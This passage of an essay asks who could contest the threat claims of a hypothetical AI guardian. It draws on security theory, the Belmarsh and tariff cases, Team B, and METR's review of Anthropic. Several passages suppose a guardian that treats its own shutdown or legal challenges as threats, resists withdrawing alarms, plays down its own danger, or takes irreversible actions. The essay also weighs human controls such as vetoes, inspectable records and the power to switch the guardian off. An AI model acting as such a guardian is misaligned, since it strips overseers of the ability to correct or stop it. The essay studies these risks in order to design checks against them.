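It is fairly easy to check whether measures are proportionate if the guardian acts in the open. Reading the biologists' private letters about politics, for instance, would clearly go beyond what the threat justifies. Secret surveillance would be much harder to detect.

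**Necessity.** Although outsiders could count the closed laboratories, they could not tell whether closing thirty would have been enough, because that depends on the hidden mechanism.

**Discrimination.** Families, lawyers and journalists would usually find out if the guardian detained researchers without trial or hurt them.

The ban should end when the threat does, perhaps because a vaccine exists. But only the guardian could describe the virus, so only the guardian would know whether the vaccine worked. People would have to trust it about when to end the ban as well as when to start it.

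**Action and long-term aim.** Everyone could see whether the guardian announced the end of the ban, reopened the laboratories and compensated the people who had lost their work.

Trust therefore matters most for Floyd's strictest requirement, that the danger be real. If it isn't, the ban is unjust under her theory, even if the guardian meets every other criterion. A guardian raising a false alarm could look the same as one raising a true alarm on every criterion outsiders can check.

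Floyd's omission of legitimate authority and consent is also more serious for a guardian than for human actors. A government that closes laboratories usually answers to courts and voters, even if a moral theory doesn't mention them. A guardian might answer to nobody, and none of the eleven criteria covers who gave it the right to decide. The law professor Fiona de Londras pointed out that permanent counter-terrorism laws fall outside a theory of exceptional measures. In response, Floyd suggests that a theory of security as routine management would need to give more weight to procedure, including the audience's consent. A guardian that closed the field through a series of small licensing decisions might also fall outside a theory of exceptional measures.

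If the guardian claimed a duty to impose the ban, outsiders could also check whether it had tried milder measures first. It might reply that any technician could have started a pandemic during the months spent trying them. That could be true, but a guardian that had never seriously considered an alternative would say the same thing.

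## Who could contest an AI guardian's threat claims?

Biologists who objected to the guardian's ban could dispute that the virus is dangerous, that the danger requires closing 300 laboratories, or that the guardian has the authority to decide. They would need knowledge that the guardian is withholding to show that the virus is harmless. They would need some of the same knowledge, and a good idea of the harm the ban does, to show that milder measures would be enough. Disputing the guardian's authority would mostly require a copy of its mandate, and they could win that dispute even if the guardian were right about the virus.

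### Four ways out of an emergency

A successful challenge might lead to desecuritization, the return of an issue from emergency treatment to normal politics. Hansen (2011), in *Reconstructing desecuritisation*, points out that nobody can achieve this by announcing that something is no longer a threat, because the announcement keeps people talking about threats. Biologists who spent a year proving the virus harmless would have this problem. Hansen sorted earlier case studies into four forms of desecuritization:

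- **Change through stabilization:** the parties stop using the language of security, although their conflict continues in the background. Détente between East and West during the Cold War is the original example.
- **Replacement:** one threat fades while another takes its place. Turkey's relations with Syria and Iran became less of a security matter as northern Iraq became more of one.
- **Rearticulation:** a political solution removes the grievance. Denmark and the German states fought over their border region in 1848–50 and 1864, but a referendum in 1920 and later policies for the minorities on each side settled the dispute.
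- **Silencing:** the issue, or the people it concerns, drop out of the discussion. After the civil war in Sierra Leone, aid organizations described female fighters as victims and camp followers. Male fighters still counted as a danger to the peace, so they received money to return to civilian life, and the women lost out.

Some scholars think one threat inevitably replaces another because a community needs an enemy to hold it together. An AI guardian might replace threats for a more mundane reason, because a standing mandate always leaves it another danger to work on. Overseers who counted the threat claims it withdrew would also have to count the new ones it made.

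Silencing could easily be mistaken for success. If the guardian renamed its ban a licensing rule, the emergency would formally end, but patients would still have no treatment. Hansen sees some merit in handing a frightening issue to technical officials for a while, since public debate might revive the panic. The danger is that decisions people could reasonably dispute are then no longer open to political debate.

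### Eastern Europe before and after 1989

The communist governments of Eastern Europe are the closest precedent for a protector that decides for itself what counts as a threat. No court could overrule them, no election could remove them, and anyone who disputed their right to rule risked prison. People who wanted change therefore tried to keep their demands below the level at which the government would call them a security matter, and to raise that level through negotiation. Wæver cites the peace researcher Egbert Jahn, who described the task as turning threats into challenges.

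Western governments helped by giving the regimes less to fear. Willy Brandt, West Germany's chancellor from 1969, spoke of "stabilizing the status quo in order to overcome the status quo". His 1970 treaties with Moscow and Warsaw accepted the borders drawn after the Second World War, which made it harder for Polish leaders to present contact with West Germans as a step towards losing territory. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the communist governments gained recognition of existing frontiers and promised to respect human rights and allow more travel and family visits. Diplomats then argued for years about what counted as interference in a country's internal affairs, and so, in effect, about how much of ordinary life a government could treat as a security matter.

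This worked slowly and unevenly. The Czechoslovak government jailed several leaders of Charter 77, a group that asked it to keep its human rights promises. Détente also required outsiders to respect the security interests of rulers they thought illegitimate, which Hansen regards as its main moral problem. Wæver claims only that détente softened the regimes enough to make another kind of change possible, not that it brought them down.

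That change came in 1989, when the elites stopped believing their own claims. The party had been able to explain away almost any failure by adding another hypothesis, but after years of economic failure it no longer could. Wæver considers the bad economy necessary but not sufficient for the collapse.

Wæver's explanation probably gives too little weight to force. Soviet tanks had rescued the Hungarian regime in 1956, but by 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev had made clear that they would not come again. In Leipzig that October, about 70,000 people marched while thousands of police and soldiers stood by, and nobody gave the order to shoot. The Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu did send troops against protesters, and they killed many before the army changed sides in December. The claim that order was at stake failed once the people expected to use force no longer acted on it.

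For an AI guardian, the nearest equivalent would be a refusal by the police, technicians or other AI systems that carry out its decisions. A guardian that acted alone would have no such inner circle. For it, losing belief would mean lowering its own risk estimates, and it could resist doing so as the communist parties did. If a predicted plague never came, the guardian could always conclude that its measures had worked. Designers could make this harder by requiring the guardian to specify, when it makes a threat claim, what evidence would lead it to withdraw the claim. For the virus ban, it might agree to withdraw the claim if independent teams found no trace of the predicted weapon-making within two years.

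### Courts

Judges can stop a measure without deciding whether the threat behind it exists. After the attacks of September 2001, the British Parliament let the home secretary detain foreign terrorist suspects indefinitely without charge. European human rights law allows such detention only in an emergency that threatens "the life of the nation", so the government declared one. Nine detainees, most held at Belmarsh prison in London, appealed. The House of Lords ruled for them by eight votes to one in *A and others v. Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004). By then most had spent almost three years in custody, according to the Law Gazette's *The incompatibility of indefinite detention*.

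Most of the judges accepted that there was an emergency, some with doubts, although the government had not shown them its secret evidence. Lord Bingham, the senior judge, thought that whether there was one was largely a political question and so poorly suited to a court. Only Lord Hoffmann rejected the claim outright. He agreed that terrorists might kill many people, but he did not think they could destroy Britain's institutions, and he wrote that laws like this one were a greater danger to the nation's life than terrorism.

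The majority tested the detentions against the government's own purpose. The government managed a similar danger from some British citizens without locking them up. It also let the foreign suspects go free if they left the country, which made little sense if they were planning attacks. Neither argument required intelligence files. A court could examine the virus ban in the same way. If the guardian had closed university laboratories but left a drug company's similar laboratory open, judges could demand a reason without knowing any virology.

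The detainees' victory was incomplete. British courts can declare a statute incompatible with human rights but cannot strike it down, so most of the men stayed in custody until March 2005, when Parliament replaced detention with control orders, a system of curfews and electronic tags. The government could also impose these orders on British citizens, so the discrimination ended partly because more people were now at risk.

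The U.S. Supreme Court took up the question of authority in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. In 2025, President Trump declared national emergencies over drug smuggling and trade deficits and imposed tariffs on imports from nearly every country. He relied on a 1977 law that lets a president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property during an emergency. In February 2026, the court ruled six to three that the law does not authorize tariffs. Three of the six also concluded that Congress must clearly grant a power of such importance, even in an emergency law.

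The Supreme Court ruled against the president without asking whether the emergencies were real. *A Legal Analysis of the Supreme Court's Tariff Ruling* (Padfield, 2026) highlights a passage in which the majority claims "no special competence" in economics or foreign affairs. The same modesty would be appropriate for a court reviewing the claims of an AI guardian that knows far more than the judges do. But the Supreme Court could rule against the president only because the statute listed his powers and tariffs were not among them. A mandate to prevent catastrophe "by all necessary means" would give judges much less to enforce.

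By the time of the ruling, about a year after the first tariffs, the government had collected more than $130 billion. Within hours, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the administration imposed replacement tariffs under another law. That law caps tariffs at 15 per cent and limits them to 150 days unless Congress extends them. The challengers had forced the president to use a narrower power, which is probably the most that people suing a determined guardian could expect.

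### Rival experts

People who want to dispute the threat itself need their own experts. In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, let outsiders examine the same secret evidence about the Soviet Union as the agency's analysts. The outsiders, known as Team B and led in part by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, concluded that the CIA had badly underestimated the danger.

Many of Team B's specific claims were wrong. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the Soviets had fewer than half that number. The team also found no evidence that the Soviet navy could detect submarines without sound, but still suggested that it might have deployed such a system. Pipes and others kept arguing that they had been right about Soviet strategy, especially Soviet plans for fighting a nuclear war. Even if they were, the exercise was not a neutral check. The organizers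 had chosen people who already thought the CIA too optimistic, and opponents of détente used the results to campaign against it.

A second opinion can raise a threat estimate as easily as lower it. If overseers hired a rival team to review the guardian and rewarded the team only for finding dangers the guardian had missed, they would get a longer list of dangers. They would also need to reward the team for finding false alarms, and to choose reviewers before knowing what those reviewers would conclude.

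### An outside review of Anthropic

METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates AI models, disputed part of Anthropic's assessment of its own risks. Anthropic's August 2026 report covered, among other things, the danger of AI speeding up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's threshold for an early warning.

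The dispute was partly about wording. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version, which METR could read, gave a best estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

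METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Readers can see METR's conclusion, some of its data and a list of what is missing.

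Anthropic's reason, like the guardian's for refusing to explain how the virus becomes dangerous, is that disclosing the evidence would increase the danger. This may well be true in both cases, but outsiders have to take it on trust. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in secrecy, which its responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, acknowledged.

METR depended on Anthropic, the company it was judging. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR also noted that it could lose future access to companies if it criticized redactions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes an earlier review whose publication Anthropic could have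 vetoed. Anthropic removed nothing, but a reviewer who knows about a veto may write more cautiously.

METR's work may still have had some effect. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reported that Anthropic had said in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thought Anthropic had already met it. On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. It is unclear whether METR prompted the change.

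Anthropic was judging a danger from its own products and had a motive to play it down. An AI guardian would more likely exaggerate threats from other people. But it would also have to estimate the danger it poses itself, and it would have the same motive to play that danger down. Outside reviewers would be most useful for checking that estimate.

### Legislatures, the public and other AI systems

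Unlike METR, a legislature can demand evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, endorsed a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see what METR could not publish. Legislators can also write expiry dates into a guardian's mandate, as the French parliament did with its health emergency. An American national emergency, by contrast, continues as long as the president renews it each year, and Congress can end it only with his signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. In early 2019 both chambers voted to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and it failed. If a guardian's powers lapsed unless legislators renewed them, its supporters would need the votes to keep them, and doubtful legislators would not have to act.

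People know what a measure does to them, even though the public has less access to evidence than anyone else and a guardian might out-argue its human opponents. Families whose children lost a place in a gene therapy trial could describe the harm done by the ban better than the guardian could. Legislators who could not follow the virology might also listen to these families with sympathy.

Other AI systems could come closest to matching the guardian's speed and knowledge. An AI reviewer could read the dangerous details of the virus and report only whether the guardian's conclusion followed, which would answer the argument for secrecy. Overseers could first test the reviewer on a mix of invented threats and real ones from the past. They would still have to trust it, and a reviewer built like the guardian might share its errors. If the two systems disagreed, a human could choose between them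 when the dispute was over a fact that people can check, such as whether a laboratory had bought a certain machine. In a dispute over how a protein would behave, the human might just pick the system that explained itself better.

### Speed, fear and silence

All these challengers except the AI systems are slow. METR took eleven weeks, the tariff cases about a year and the Belmarsh case three years. A guardian searching forty laboratories in one night would finish before a judge had read the application. Court rulings could still limit the next search, but they would do little for anyone harmed by the first.

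A guardian might also count its challengers among the threats. Communist governments routinely treated dissidents as agents of the West. A guardian that treated its own shutdown as a disaster could treat a lawsuit the same way, without any malice. Designers could forbid it to treat legal challenges, elections and inspections as threats. The ban would also need to cover indirect measures, such as delaying a critic's laboratory supplies on other grounds.

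Some people would never object. In a 2000 article in the journal *Millennium*, Hansen criticized the Copenhagen School for overlooking people whose situation would get worse if they spoke about it. She discussed women in Pakistan who were at risk of so-called honour killings. Under the law at the time, a woman who reported a rape and could not prove it risked prosecution for sex outside marriage. Someone who looked only for spoken claims would find no security problem there, because the women had good reason to keep quiet.

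Under an AI guardian, a biologist might suspect that questioning the ban would raise her risk score. If she and her colleagues said nothing, the guardian and its overseers could mistake their silence for agreement. An anonymous complaints office would help only if the guardian could not identify who used it, which is hard to ensure when it reads everyone's messages.

Hansen also pointed out that some people in danger do not form a group that could speak for itself. The patients whom an undeveloped treatment would have cured are like this, since most would never learn that the ban had affected them.

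### What a challenger needs

To contest a threat claim fully, a challenger needs access to the evidence, the competence to judge it, the authority to refuse the measure and the power to reverse it. None of the human challengers in these cases had all four.

| Challenger | Access to evidence | Competence to judge it | Authority to refuse | Power to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House of Lords, 2004 | Not the secret files | On law and fairness, less on terrorism | Partial | No, only Parliament could change the statute |
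| Supreme Court, 2026 | Enough to interpret the statute | On law, not on the emergency | Yes | Yes, but new tariffs followed within hours |
| Team B, 1976 | Yes | Yes, but its members shared a view | No | No |
| METR, 2026 | Extensive, but it could publish little | Yes, with wide uncertainty | No | No |

The courts could refuse the proposed measures but did not judge the evidence themselves, and the experts who saw the evidence had no such power. An AI guardian's overseers would need both the power to refuse and the ability to judge the evidence, for instance through a court with its own scientists and the right to see all the evidence.

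Humans could have access to a guardian's evidence if its designers insisted on it from the start. The guardian would have to keep records that others could inspect. People would also need some sensors it did not control, or they would see only what it chose to record. British terrorism cases show the limits of partial access. Security-cleared lawyers, called special advocates, may read the secret evidence against a suspect but generally cannot discuss it with him once they have seen it. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights found that this arrangement had left some of the Belmarsh detainees unable to answer the case against them.

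Competence is the hardest condition to meet against a more capable assessor. A forecast of what a hidden group will do with a virus has no quick check, unlike a sudoku solution, which is much easier to check than to find. The problem may get worse, because *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that model capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also becoming harder to measure. Humans would probably lose the ability to dispute the guardian's threat estimates long before they lost the ability to judge whether a measure was cruel, inconsistent or outside the mandate.

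Authority does not depend on intelligence. Judges regularly rule against companies whose engineers understand the product far better than the judges do, and a law could let an ordinary jury refuse a guardian's request. The refusal would have an effect only if the guardian obeyed it or people could enforce it.

Enforcement requires the power to reverse what the guardian has done and to switch it off if necessary. Humans could keep this power by controlling the guardian's electricity supply and the machines it uses, but each new task they handed over would weaken that control. They would therefore need to secure it before the guardian became hard to understand. Even then, some of the guardian's actions would be permanent. People could reopen a laboratory it had closed, but they might be unable to replace a unique collection of samples it had burned.

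### The danger of a veto

A veto held by people who know less than the guardian could be fatal in a real emergency. On the morning of 7 December 1941, two radar operators in Hawaii detected a large group of aircraft on their way to attack Pearl Harbor. The officer who took their report told them not to worry, because he knew that some American bombers were due.

A human who overrules a warning can also be right. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, couldn't prove the system was wrong, but he thought a real attack was unlikely to begin with so few missiles, so he reported the warning as a false alarm. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight on clouds as missile launches.

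Two anecdotes don't show how often humans would be right, but the earlier example of the guardian's errors shows roughly how accurate they would have to be. An alarm had a 9 per cent chance of being real, a catastrophe would kill 8 billion people and a measure would remove half the risk. The measure would also do harm equal to 4,000 deaths and carry a 1 in 10,000 chance of a loss as great as the catastrophe, such as the permanent end of self-government. On average, blocking the measure after a false alarm would save the equivalent of 804,000 lives, while blocking it after a true one would lose about 4 billion. False alarms would be about ten times as common as true ones, so a veto would do more good than harm only if the overseers were nearly 500 times as likely to block the measure after a false alarm as after a true one, which people who could not follow the evidence could not do.

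If the measure itself were more dangerous, with a 1 in 100 chance of permanently ending self-government, the overseers would need to refuse false alarms only about five times as often as true ones. These probabilities are also guesses, but they suggest keeping a veto for measures that would make the guardian harder to refuse in future, such as control of the police or the power grid, and using a weaker check for the rest.

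American surveillance law already contains a weaker check of this kind. In an emergency, the attorney general can authorize a wiretap on a suspected foreign agent immediately, but must apply to a court within seven days. A guardian could likewise search the forty laboratories tonight and defend the search in court next week. If it failed to convince the court, its power to search would be suspended. This would remove much of the danger of delay, as long as the measure was temporary and the guardian still had to obey the court afterwards.

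If the only way to stop a real catastrophe were to give the guardian a power that nobody could take back, the overseers would have to decide before it acted, on evidence they might not understand. Either granting or refusing the power could be a permanent mistake.
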